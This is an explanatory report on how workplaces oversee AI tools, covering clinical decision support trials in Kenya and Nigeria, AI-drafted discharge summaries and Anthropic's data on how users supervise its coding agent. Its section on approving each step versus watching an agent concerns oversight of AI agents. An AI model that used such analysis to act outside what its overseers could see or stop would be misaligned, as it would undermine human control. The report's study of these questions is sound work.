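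Some of the nurses' habits could also have done harm. They often waited for more information to appear in a patient's record before they felt confident enough to call, and when they saved up several patients for one call, the first patient had to wait. Sepsis Watch was meant to give staff a few hours' warning, and waiting uses up part of that time. The wait might still be worthwhile if it spares physicians false alarms and makes them more ready to act. To find out, the hospital would have to compare the times of the alert, the call and the treatment for patients who did have sepsis.

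### An AI safety check in Kenyan clinics

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. As clinicians fill in a patient's record, a tool called AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check it at each stage. A green light means no concerns, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

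Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, was treating a four-month-old boy for what seemed to be a cold when a yellow alert from an AI tool suggested checking his heart. Njeri listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect (WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026)). The alert was useful because it led Njeri to get new evidence from the patient.

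*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics between late January and mid-April 2025. Penda gave the AI decision-support tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the other half, the tool ran in the background without showing them anything, so Penda knew which warnings they would have received. Physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

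At first, clinicians who could see the red warnings resolved barely more problems than those who could not. In both groups, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with at least one red warning still in place. Penda watched clinicians at work and found several reasons. The tool had become slow because so many people were using it at once. It also prompted clinicians for patient history details that Penda did not routinely collect, and for tests its clinics did not have.

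Another reason was that some clinicians had a habit of writing up their notes after the visit, so a patient might already have gone to collect the medicine before the tool could check the prescription. Writing notes late may have done little harm when they were only a record, but it defeated a safeguard that relied on them, without anyone having to decide to skip the check.

Penda made the tool faster and changed when it gave warnings. From March, it also coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit, appointed experienced colleagues to help them, and showed each clinician how their share of unresolved warnings compared with others'. That share fell to about 20 percent of visits, while it stayed near 40 percent among clinicians without the tool. The physicians' ratings changed as well:

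| Type of error | Reduction with AI in the first month | Reduction with AI once coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that active coaching works. Coaching may well have helped, but by then clinicians also had a faster tool, fewer pointless warnings and a month's practice. Their choice of tests did not improve, and the uncertainty ranges for treatment errors overlap, so chance may explain part of the difference. Even so, the first month suggests that employers take a risk when they install an AI system and expect their staff to work out how to use it.

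Ranking clinicians by unresolved warnings risks penalising good judgement. One clinician complained of getting red warnings about injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Rightly ignoring such a warning counted against the clinician in the same way as carelessly dismissing one. Clinicians could improve their scores by giving better care, but also by following bad advice or writing notes that satisfied the program.

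### Better notes and better care

The physicians who rated Penda's visits saw only the records, and the tool encourages clinicians to write fuller ones, which could affect the ratings. For *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked 21 community health workers in Kano, Nigeria, to write a care plan for each patient, read an AI system's feedback and then revise the plan. A physician examined the same patient independently and later compared the two versions without knowing which was which. University physicians judged some of the plans from the notes alone.

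The university physicians preferred the plans revised with AI, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. They had less training than Penda's clinical officers, and they may have taken less care because nobody used their plans to treat patients. But the study shows that AI can improve a record more than the decisions in it, and some of Penda's gains may reflect better records rather than better decisions.

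A later trial at Penda measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,347 of their patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the uncertainty range was 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. One of the trial's researchers told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

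Reviewers again rated the records of clinicians with AI more highly. They also examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 92 percent safe and appropriate, but thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72 percent of cases. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in about a fifth of cases and partly in more than half. Some may have had good reasons that they did not write down, but many sound warnings were apparently still handled poorly. The trial added no incentives or enforcement to make clinicians use the tool.

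The trial started in the same network only four days after the earlier study ended. Some clinicians in the comparison group may therefore have already learned from the tool, which would make its effect look smaller. Korom and colleagues saw signs of such learning. By the end of their study, the share of visits in which the tool's first check was red had fallen from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who used it, and had hardly changed among the rest.

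### From approving each step to watching an agent

Programmers have changed how they supervise AI agents without a procedure requiring it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can let it act without asking.

People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving individual steps to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI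 agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often than new ones.

The interruption rate is a poor measure of how well people monitor an agent. In Anthropic's sample, 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped it because they already had enough help. The rate also depends on how long a turn lasts. If a new user's turns contained 10 actions and an experienced user's contained 30, the rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 percent of turns would be a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 per 100 actions.

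People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually keen users. They may have trusted the agent more from the start, and may give it harder tasks that need more guidance. Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, went from intervening 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both trends as encouraging. That may be right, but it means that a rise or fall in interruptions cannot by itself show whether people supervise well.

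Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This is plausible, since somebody who approves two hundred actions in a day may stop reading them. But the data don't show that people catch more harmful actions by watching an agent work than by approving each action, because they don't include how many harmful actions each method lets through. Anthropic also sells agents, so it has an interest in the answer.

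Software is also a favourable case, because programmers can test and review code before they release it. If an agent sends prescriptions to a pharmacy, a doctor who notices a mistake a minute later may be too late to stop it. A workplace could let the agent take reversible steps freely and require approval for the rest. This might add little delay, because only 0.8 percent of actions in a separate sample from Anthropic's business customers appeared to be irreversible. However, Claude made that estimate by classifying each action from limited context, and someone would still have to define "irreversible" for each job.

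The question is already pressing because Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic data that run to April 2026.

### Repairs that nobody else can see

Much of the work people do to make AI useful is not visible in the final product. Users repeatedly have to explain things a colleague would already know, such as that "article" means an academic article or that slides must follow the employer's template. Larsen-Ledet (2026), in *Generative AI at Work*, calls this routine explaining "mundane articulation" and distinguishes it from explanations that help people think through their own task. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how much time either kind takes.

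Corrections to the AI's output can be just as invisible. Suppose an AI's drafts of a hospital's discharge letters always give an outdated dose for one drug. Twenty doctors know about the fault, and each corrects it three times a month. Sixty patients a month get the right dose, and the hospital's records show no errors. The staff who deal with the supplier haven't heard of the fault, so nobody asks the supplier to fix it. A new doctor who doesn't know about it then signs a draft unchanged, and the letter goes out with the outdated dose.

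The experienced doctors have been diligent in each case, which has made the system look better than it is. Managers may even conclude from the clean record that the doctors need less time for checking. Woods described this problem, in which managers don't see difficulties because workers handle them well.

Using an unofficial tool, as the Swedish physicians did with ChatGPT, hides even more because the hospital does not know there is an AI output to check. Other people skip the check, which saves time whenever the output is right.

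Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, summarize three years of research at MIT, including interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies. They warn that workers have an incentive to take shortcuts with AI, producing work that looks impressive but contains errors or hides a lack of understanding. They suggest that employers plant random errors and reward people who catch them. In this summary, they do not report how often workers take such shortcuts. Planted errors would show who is checking, but they would not uncover the outdated dose, because employers can only plant errors they already know about.

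One Danish radiology department introduced AI as a second reader and encouraged clinicians to note where they disagreed with it and discuss the patterns together, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration*. Clinicians in Danish hospitals also often assessed a case themselves before consulting the AI, much as Siddique recommends. The article presents these habits as intelligent adaptation but gives no evidence about patients' outcomes. The clearest advantage of sharing disagreements is that a colleague, a manager or the supplier can learn from what a clinician would otherwise have kept private.

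Penda got some of the same benefit without asking anyone to write a report. Its system kept the AI's output alongside the final record, so managers could see what clinicians had changed. A hospital that kept both versions of each discharge letter could find the repeated dose correction with a simple search.

### Telling protective adaptation from drift

Workers' adaptations clearly affect whether anybody acts on an AI output. There is much less evidence that they prevent harm, and the same group of people can develop good and bad ones together, as the Duke nurses may have done. A workplace can sort them by asking four questions about each practice:

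- Does it add information or a check, or does it remove one?
- Can people who do not take part in it see it?
- If it lets a mistake through, can somebody still undo the result?
- Has anyone examined the cases in which it failed?

The answers differ a good deal for the practices described so far.

| Practice | Adds information or a check? | Visible to others? | Can people undo a mistake? | Failures to examine |
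|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for more data before phoning a physician | Yes, but later | Only if someone compares alert and call times | Not if treatment comes too late | Sepsis patients with a late call or none |
| Writing notes after the visit | No, it disables a check | Yes, to someone watching the clinic | Not once the patient has taken the medicine | Prescriptions that the tool flagged too late |
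| Watching an agent instead of approving each step | It replaces one check with another | Yes, if the session is recorded | Usually, in software | Harmful actions that nobody stopped |
| Quietly correcting a repeated fault | Yes | No | Yes, until someone acts on the output | The same fault in other people's work |
| Recording and discussing disagreements with the AI | Yes | Yes | Often, if the discussion comes soon enough | Cases that the clinician and the AI both got wrong |

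An adaptation can do badly on one question and still make the work safer. Workers who quietly correct an AI's errors protect the current patient, so a hospital should make those corrections visible rather than forbid them. Removing a check can also be safe, as it was when the Swedish breast-screening trial dropped the second reader for most scans. Unlike in drift, researchers examined the failures by counting the cancers that screening missed.

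Adding a check can also achieve very little. The health workers in Kano considered each AI recommendation before accepting it, but this filtered out few of the unhelpful ones. The last question therefore matters most, and it has to be about failures because, as Leveson argued, past success is a poor guide to safety. The workplace also has to ask it again from time to time, because a nurse who waits ten minutes for another test result this year may wait half an hour next year without anyone having decided on the change.

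Examining failures at Duke would start with the patients nobody phoned about. One emergency physician told Sandhu about at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch, and did not know how they had been missed. The model may have rated their risk too low, or a nurse may have been waiting for more information. Each problem would need a different fix, and the hospital could find out which had occurred by checking the colour of the patients' cards.

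## How to find out which source is at work in a workflow

It is harder to find out what protects people when nothing has gone wrong. A hospital can investigate a missed case of sepsis, but a patient who comes to no harm leaves no sign of what prevented it. The workplace's habits are also not in its written rules.

Galey and colleagues, who described constructed safety in six kinds of work, also tried out a method for finding it. They worked in the aeronautics industry, with people who 3D-print metal parts and can breathe in tiny metal particles while doing so. The method, set out in *From Regulated and Managed to Constructive Safety in the Industry*, has three steps:

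1. List the safety practices that the organization prescribes, such as risk assessments and protective equipment.
2. Observe how people do the work, how they manage its dangers, and when the particles reach them.
3. Confront a worker with the record of that work and discuss it, to find safety practices that are still developing.

The third step revealed strategies that workers had developed, alone or together, as well as written requirements that drew on knowledge of what workers did.

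Supporters of all three views could accept this procedure. It gives defenders of rules a full list of the rules and a way to see whether anyone uses them, and defenders of adaptation a record of skilled work. Those who think safety is constructed can look for movement between the rules and the skilled work.

Galey and colleagues held only one such interview and call the work exploratory. One person's account can't show whether their coworkers share a practice. Somebody who has to explain a habit may also think of a better reason than the one they had at the time. Nor can an interview show whether the practice reduced anyone's exposure.

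### From patient record to signed summary

The AI-drafted letter to the family doctor, usually called a discharge summary, is a good test of the method. In a Stanford pilot, a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the patient's admission notes and daily progress notes each night and drafted an account of the stay, which physicians could use or ignore (*Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes*). The system ran at midnight and emailed its drafts to the physicians, according to *MedAgentBrief*, an abstract on the pilot. In ten weeks it produced 384 drafts for 11 physicians, who used 219 of them, with edits, in the final summary. They gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25 and inaccuracies in 20.

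A draft written at midnight can't include anything that happens on the morning the patient goes home. Suppose a hospital sets up its workflow in a similar way:

1. During the stay, staff enter notes, test results and prescriptions in the patient's record.
2. At midnight, the AI drafts an account of the stay from the notes.
3. The prescribing system adds the list of drugs.
4. A doctor compares the draft with the record and edits it.
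5. Software compares every dose in the text with the prescription chart, and blocks the signature while any of them differ.
6. The doctor signs the summary and the hospital sends it.

The three prescribed safeguards are software that blocks wrong doses, a rule requiring the doctor to trace each important statement to its source, and a rule requiring the doctor to list any tests still awaiting results.

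An observer then spends a few days with the doctors. One experienced doctor starts by reading everything staff have entered since midnight, which no rule requires. For the third step, the observer shows this doctor the draft, the signed version and the times the doctor opened each page, and asks why the doctor opened them in that order. The doctor says a draft once listed a drug as continuing when the team had stopped it that morning. Two colleagues have since copied the habit.

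The observer might easily have missed this on a quiet day or while following a different doctor. Other methods cover more of the work, but each has its own gaps.

### Mapping how the steps depend on one another

Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) treats a workflow as a set of functions, or activities that produce something. An analyst decides what to study, identifies the functions and finds out how each one varies in practice. The analyst then works out how variation in one function could combine with variation in others, and what to do about it. *Hospital discharge of the elderly* explains that because the people who do the work define the functions, the map shows what they actually do rather than the prescribed procedure.

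The analyst describes each function under six headings. *Patient Harm and Institutional Avoidability of Out-of-Hours Discharge From Intensive Care* defines them with examples from intensive care. For the doctor's check of the draft, they might look like this:

| Aspect | Meaning | Checking the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function | The draft arrives |
| Output | What it produces | An edited summary, ready to sign |
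| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The morning's notes are in the record |
| Resource | What it needs | The doctor's time and access to the record |
| Control | What governs it | The hospital's checking rules |
| Time | Any limits on when it happens | Before the patient leaves |

The map connects functions wherever the output of one becomes an input or a condition of another. Here it shows a danger that nobody would find by examining the steps separately. If a senior doctor stops a drug at nine, transport for the patient arrives at ten, and the senior doctor writes the note at eleven, each of those times is normal and nobody has broken a rule. But the doctor who checks the summary before the patient leaves will find that the draft and the record agree, because neither shows that the drug was stopped.

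FRAM is also good at exposing prescribed checks that people don't really carry out. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, a 2026 study of a veterinary hospital, cites research by Schutijser and colleagues in which staff skipped medication double-checks or did them superficially because of time pressure, interruptions and a lack of resources. FRAM can also find unwritten practices before a machine disrupts them. Designers often work from textbooks and policies, so researchers planning a robot to assist with wound care built a FRAM model from 28 observations (*Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems*).

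A map of the discharge workflow would show that a late note can slip through but not how often, because the method does not count anything. Maps can also grow too complicated to read, so that analysts have to simplify them. *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects* raises the concern that clinicians without FRAM experience may not understand the maps, which matters because the doctors are the people who could say that a map is wrong.

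### What computer logs show

Most hospital record systems log who opened, changed or signed each document, and when. An analyst can write the prescribed process as a sequence of events, then use software to compare every patient's log with it and list any missing or out-of-order steps. Computer scientists call this conformance checking. It covers thousands of patients, including those discharged on a Sunday night, when no observer is there.

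If the log shows that a doctor opened a four-page draft and signed it 40 seconds later without opening anything else, the doctor did not trace the draft's statements to their sources. But a record of the doctor opening a scan report doesn't prove that they read it. The log also misses phone calls, although ringing the ward to ask whether anything changed that morning may be the best check of all.

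Comparing the AI's draft with the signed version reveals more. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 US patient visits for which an AI system had drafted the note from the conversation. They split each clinician's changes into edits with one purpose each and considered whether the AI's input supported them. They estimate that more than 45 percent of the edited notes contained at least one change that the input did not support.

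Jeong and colleagues divided edits to learn which are safe to train a model on, but the same division helps to identify safeguards. If the AI had a fact and left it out, a program or a second reader with the same material could have caught the omission. Only a person with the relevant knowledge could have supplied something the clinician added from an examination or a talk with a colleague. The analyst still has to check where an added fact came from, because it may have been in a part of the patient's record that the AI never received.

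In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight coders reviewed 200 encounters and found that clinicians changed orders, symptoms, prescriptions and diagnoses far more often than they changed the style.

A small number of edits is harder to interpret. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025), a study from NYU Langone Health, AI drafts needed less editing than physicians' own summaries to approach a quality standard, but they contained more confabulations, or invented details. A hospital that looked only at edit counts could conclude that the AI drafts were safer than the physicians' summaries.

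Somebody therefore has to read a sample of the signed summaries, and an AI system could not reliably do this in April 2026. *CareTransition-Audit* (Dasula, Desikan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on auditing 50 discharge summaries against a 46-question checklist. The best models reached only moderate agreement with clinicians, about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. All of them had trouble recognizing when a summary was ambiguous.

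### A single number for the gap

Observation and mapping take a lot of skilled time. *Developing human-centred safety indicators* describes finding the differences between work as imagined and work as done as potentially costly and complex. It is a research summary from IOSH, a British professional body for workplace safety that helped to commission the research. ENEA, the Italian national agency for new technologies and energy, led a project to make finding these differences cheaper.

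The project's indicator is called "allostatic load", after the physiological term for the wear that repeated stress causes in the body. *Development and measurement of a resilience indicator for cyber-socio-technical systems* (De Nicola, Villani and Sujan, 2023) bases the indicator on FRAM. Researchers model the process as managers and documents describe it, then collect descriptions from many of the people who carry it out. According to ENEA's *Innovation*, the questionnaires are "dynamic", and AI tools analyse and quantify the gap between the two sets of descriptions.

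The team tried this method at a pharmaceutical plant and at a company that makes semi-finished aluminium products. At the aluminium company, the team identified the functions that managers should monitor more closely, and at the pharmaceutical plant it also found ways to make the work more efficient. These cases tested whether the method was feasible, not whether workplaces with a higher load have more accidents. Outsiders can't examine the cases closely because the project, called H(CS)2I, keeps its validation material confidential.

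A large gap is not necessarily bad. De Nicola told ENEA's press office that some departures from procedure are regrettable, while others are necessary to finish the job. In the discharge example, one ward might skip the tracing rule, while another might follow it and also read the entries made since midnight. Both depart from the procedure, and both could get the same score on the indicator. The indicator is useful for deciding where to send an observer, provided doctors answer honestly about the checks they skip.

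### Seventeen parts of a wing-spar analysis

All these methods start from work that people already do. An organization that is still deciding where to use AI can start from the design of each step instead. The most detailed example comes from engineering. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) divided the structural analysis of an aluminium wing spar into 17 units of work and recorded, before the analysis began, what AI could do in each unit and what would justify relying on the result.

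Tan assigns each unit by asking a series of questions. If an established tool does the job and AI would add nothing worthwhile, people keep using the tool. If AI cannot usefully contribute or is not permitted to, people do the work without it. If AI can help but may not produce the final result, it gives advice and an authorized person decides. If AI may produce the result and a sound, fixed computer check exists, that check determines whether the result is admitted. If there is no such check, a statistical test calibrated on many similar cases can be used instead. If there is no such test either, an authorized person must accept or reject the AI's work.

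| What justifies relying on the result | AI's role | Units |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed computer check | Writes the program | Generating the 3D model of the spar |
| Established tools | None | Dividing the model into small elements; preparing and checking the solver's input; solving; extracting and checking results; comparing results with the criteria; assembling the report's numbers |
| A person's acceptance of AI work | Produces a draft, values or the model under review | Specifying the geometry; judging whether the 3D model suits the analysis; writing the acceptance criteria; writing the report's text |
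| A person's own decision | Gathers evidence and usually proposes findings | Judging the division into elements; choosing loads and simplifications; judging the analysis; interpreting results; responding to unresolved criteria; reviewing the whole study |

The one unit with a fixed check used Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote a program to produce the 3D model. Tan had tested the check beforehand on 15 deliberately faulty shapes, and it rejected all of them. The 3D model passed all 23 measurements on Claude's first attempt. If three attempts had failed, an engineer would have written the program and put it through the same check.

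A hospital discharge summary would divide up in much the same way. The drug list comes from an established tool, the account of the stay is an AI draft that a doctor must accept, and a comparison of doses is a fixed check. Because the hospital writes thousands of similar summaries, it could also use a statistical test, which Tan could not do for a single wing spar. If the test were fixed in advance, 299 accepted summaries without an error would support a claim, at 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 in 100 accepted summaries are wrong. The hospital would need a new sample for each new version of the AI system.

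Tan also identifies a danger in dividing work this way. A reviewer who checks only the part left to them will miss anything assigned to neither them nor the software. The hospital's software could confirm that a dose matches the chart while the doctor concentrates on the account of the stay, and nobody would consider whether the patient should still be taking the drug.

In the wing-spar analysis, Tan's rule for judging stress allowed for misleading peaks where the spar was clamped, but a peak also appeared at the other end, where the load was applied, which the rule did not cover. The calculated stress there rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals when Tan used smaller elements, far more than the 5 percent change the rule allowed. The software therefore did not pass the spar on stress, even though the higher figure was only about half the metal's limit. Tan left the rule unchanged, referred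 the question to engineering judgement and recorded the gap for a future version.

This was a single analysis, and Tan designed the scheme, approved the criteria and made all the judgements. The allocation also shows only what should protect the result. Tan states that a person's acceptance guarantees that somebody with authority accepted the work, not that they were right, so a doctor who signs without reading would meet the requirement. A table like this can therefore replace the list of prescribed safeguards, which is the first of Galey and colleagues' steps, but someone still has to watch the work.

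### Three questions about each safeguard

Once the hospital has a list of rules, limits, checks and habits, it can test each one by imagining a change:

- **What would happen if the rule or technical limit were gone?** If the protection would disappear, it comes from the rule.
- **What would happen if the doctor had to accept the draft?** If errors would now get through, the protection depends on operator judgement.
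- **What would happen if a newcomer replaced an experienced colleague?** If the newcomer knows every written rule and errors would still get through, the protection depends on something the rules leave out.

| Safeguard | No rule or limit | Doctor must accept the draft | Newcomer takes over | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software blocks wrong doses | Fails | Still works | Still works | Rule-based safety |
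| Doctor traces important statements | Some doctors stop | Doctor finds errors but cannot correct them | Weaker, because the newcomer may misjudge what is important | A rule that relies on judgement |
| Doctor remembers the patient and spots a false statement | No change | Fails | Fails if the newcomer never met the patient | Operator judgement |
| Doctor reads entries made since midnight | No rule to remove | Doctor finds changes but cannot add them | Fails until somebody explains the habit | Adaptive practice |

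The newcomer question has similar answers for a doctor's memory of a patient and for the midnight habit. To tell them apart, the hospital can ask whether a colleague could pass the safeguard on. Anyone can explain the habit in a sentence, and it then helps with every patient, whereas a memory of one patient helps only with that patient.

Several safeguards may cover the same error, so removing one may have no effect that patients would notice. *CARE* (2026) reports a small test of software that points out facts an AI summary may have left out. Three clinicians, all co-authors, reviewed 25 documents each. With the software's help, each marked more of the real omissions, and they marked about 52 percent of the sentences it flagged. But they could see the flags as they worked, so the overlap does not show which omissions they would have found alone. A hospital could find out by having doctors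 record their own findings before the flags appear.

Answers to these questions are only informed guesses, and doctors may overestimate how much they would catch. A randomized trial at a university hospital will provide better evidence on two of them. *The accuracy and efficacy of large language model written hospital course summaries* describes the trial, which compares ordinary summaries with AI summaries edited by specialists, AI summaries edited by residents (doctors still in training), and unedited AI summaries. The unedited summaries will show what happens when people have to accept the draft. The residents are a rougher stand-in for newcomers, because a resident who has seen the patient every day may know more about the stay than the specialist. A hospital without a trial can look at times when a safeguard happened to be missing, such as a day when the dose software was down or a new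 doctor's first month.

### When a habit becomes a rule

Suppose the hospital hears about the midnight habit and adds a rule that, before signing, doctors must read every entry made since midnight. An auditor now records the work of doctors who already did this as compliance, so the protection appears to come from the rule, although the rule hasn't changed what those doctors do.

The answers to the three questions differ among doctors on the same ward. Without the rule, the experienced doctors would keep reading the entries, but most newcomers would not. So although both groups do the same thing, the rule protects the newcomers' patients and habit protects the experienced doctors' patients. As the doctors who remember the stopped drug leave, more of their successors will read the entries only because they have to. In a few years, removing the rule might remove the protection entirely.

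NYU Langone took a similar step before its AI system wrote anything. The team found no agreed definition of a good account of a hospital stay, so it spent weeks working one out with the physicians who write these accounts. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes the resulting standard, the "4Cs": complete, concise, cohesive and confabulation free. The team then wrote its instructions for the AI, so what experienced physicians had known but not written down could influence a draft before any of them read it.

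The instruction had an uneven effect. Physicians rated the AI's drafts higher than their colleagues' summaries for completeness, but the drafts contained more confabulations, which the fourth C rules out. An instruction to a language model is therefore not a technical limit like the dose check, and the hospital still depends on people to check for confabulations. A physician who had to accept the draft would pass them on.

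The hospital with the midnight rule can find out what its doctors rely on by watching them when conditions change. If the supplier moves the nightly drafting from midnight to eight in the evening, doctors who follow only the rule's wording will miss four hours of entries, though the log will show that they complied. Those who know why the rule exists will read the entries from eight onward and may ask someone to correct the rule.

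## How to measure what each source contributes

A hospital that has discovered its doctors' midnight habit still does not know how many errors the habit stops, or whether extra checking time or better software would protect more patients. It needs estimates of these effects, and the easiest ones to calculate are too optimistic.

### A person and an AI looking for the same hazards

In a recent test of laboratory safety, AI models failed to identify more than 70 percent of hazards, and the researchers who ran it concluded that the models were unsafe to use in laboratories. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects that they had tested the models alone, whereas in a real laboratory a person would be looking too. If a person finds 80 percent of hazards and an AI finds 70 percent, both will miss the same hazard only 6 percent of the time:

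0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

The person alone would miss 20 percent, so this is a large improvement. But the calculation assumes the person's misses and the AI's are independent, meaning that the person is as good at spotting the hazards the AI missed as at spotting the others.

It is doubtful that a person and an AI miss hazards independently, because automation bias may make the person less careful and both may find the same hazards hard to spot. Even different AI systems share blind spots. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewers, which caught between 30 and 71 errors each. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eleven missing any particular error would have been less than 1 in 5,000, but all of them missed the same seven. Several of the reviewers were versions of the same model,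 which partly explains the overlap. People and AI can also find the same cases difficult. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, found that radiologists struggled with the mammograms about which two AI systems were least certain.

To calculate the result without assuming independence, let *a* be the share of hazards the AI misses, *c* the person's catch rate and *d* the person's wrongful override rate. Then:

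joint miss rate = a(1 − c) + (1 − a)d

The first part covers hazards that neither of them finds, and the second covers hazards that the AI found and the person dismissed. If the AI misses 30 percent, and the person catches half of those misses and dismisses 5 percent of the correct findings, the result is:

0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.185

So together they miss 18.5 percent, only slightly less than the 20 percent the person misses alone. With these values of *a* and *d*, the AI helps only if the person's catch rate is above 45 percent.

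*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides a real pair of rates. Twelve experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, 26 of which the researchers had replaced with wrong ones. The experts knew the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They disagreed with 44 percent of the planted ratings and 10 percent of the correct ones. The table includes these rates to show what they would mean, although rating videos differs from finding hazards.

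| The person's behaviour, with an AI that misses 30% | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses, no wrongful overrides | 80% | 0% | 6% |
| Catches half of the AI's misses | 50% | 5% | 18.5% |
| Breaks even with working alone | 45% | 5% | 20% |
| Performs like the experts of Dong and colleagues | 44% | 10% | 23.8% |
| Looks only at what the AI flagged | 0% | 5% | 33.5% |

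A reviewer who checks only the cases the AI flagged does worse than the AI alone. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food-assistance payments, illustrates the benefit of also checking cases the AI did not flag, which makes the result depend less on how much the AI detects.

Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on whether people act on the AI's warnings, and that errors the person and the AI share are the most dangerous. The argument is strongest where people do badly on their own. A tired researcher on a night shift, for example, might find only half of the hazards. Even if this researcher catches 20 percent of the AI's misses and wrongly dismisses 5 percent of its findings, the two together miss 27.5 percent of the hazards, compared with 50 percent for the researcher alone.

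An employer has to know how well its staff work without AI. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) suggests occasionally giving less experienced workers tasks to do without it.

### Why the contributions do not add up

The same problem arises when a hospital tries to divide the credit between a rule and its doctors' judgement. The earlier example of AI-drafted discharge summaries can illustrate this, using invented counts of the errors that could harm a patient.

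| Safeguards in place | Harmful errors per 1,000 summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| The rule alone | 8 |
| Judgement alone | 10 |
| Both | 3 |

Out of 20 errors, the rule alone prevents 12, judgement alone prevents 10, and the two together prevent 17. Adding the separate effects gives 22 because it counts the errors that either safeguard would stop twice.

How much credit each safeguard gets depends on which one the hospital introduces first:

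| Order of introduction | Errors prevented by the rule | Errors prevented by judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Rule first | 20 − 8 = 12 | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| Judgement first | 10 − 3 = 7 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 9.5 | 7.5 |

The averages add up to 17, as they should. Economists call this way of sharing credit the Shapley value. It divides the credit fairly, but it is a poor guide to what the hospital should cut. If the hospital already has both safeguards and stops its doctors from correcting drafts, errors will rise from 3 to 8, an increase of five rather than the average of 7.5. If it drops the rule instead, errors will rise by seven. A hospital that has neither safeguard and can adopt only one should compare the 12 errors the rule prevents on its own with the 10 that doctors' corrections prevent on their own.

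Amalberti's formula, which adds rule-based and managed safety, therefore has no single pair of inputs. But the four error counts can help test his claim that rules reduce skill. In this example, the rule alone lets through 40 percent of errors and judgement alone lets through 50 percent. If the two worked independently, together they would let through 20 percent, or four errors. Three got through, so the doctors did slightly better with the rule than if the two were independent. If the rule had made them less careful, more than four errors should have got through.

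A weakness of this test is that a rule that removes wrong doses leaves doctors with a different mix of errors, which may be easier or harder to spot. The hospital would have to compare how often doctors catch the same kind of error with and without the rule.

Including adaptive practice as a third source raises the number of safeguard combinations to measure from four to eight, and each source's contribution is then averaged over the six orders in which the sources can be added. Adaptive practice is also the hardest source to remove for a test, because doctors cannot unlearn their habits on request.

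### Introducing a rule in stages

A hospital can measure what one safeguard contributes without sending out 1,000 unchecked summaries, which no hospital should do. It can record which errors that safeguard lets through, then apply the others before anything reaches a patient. For example, some doctors could sign summaries without the dose software, and the hospital could run the software on the signed summaries before sending them. Doctors who know about this later check may be less careful, so the result may understate what they would catch if there were none.

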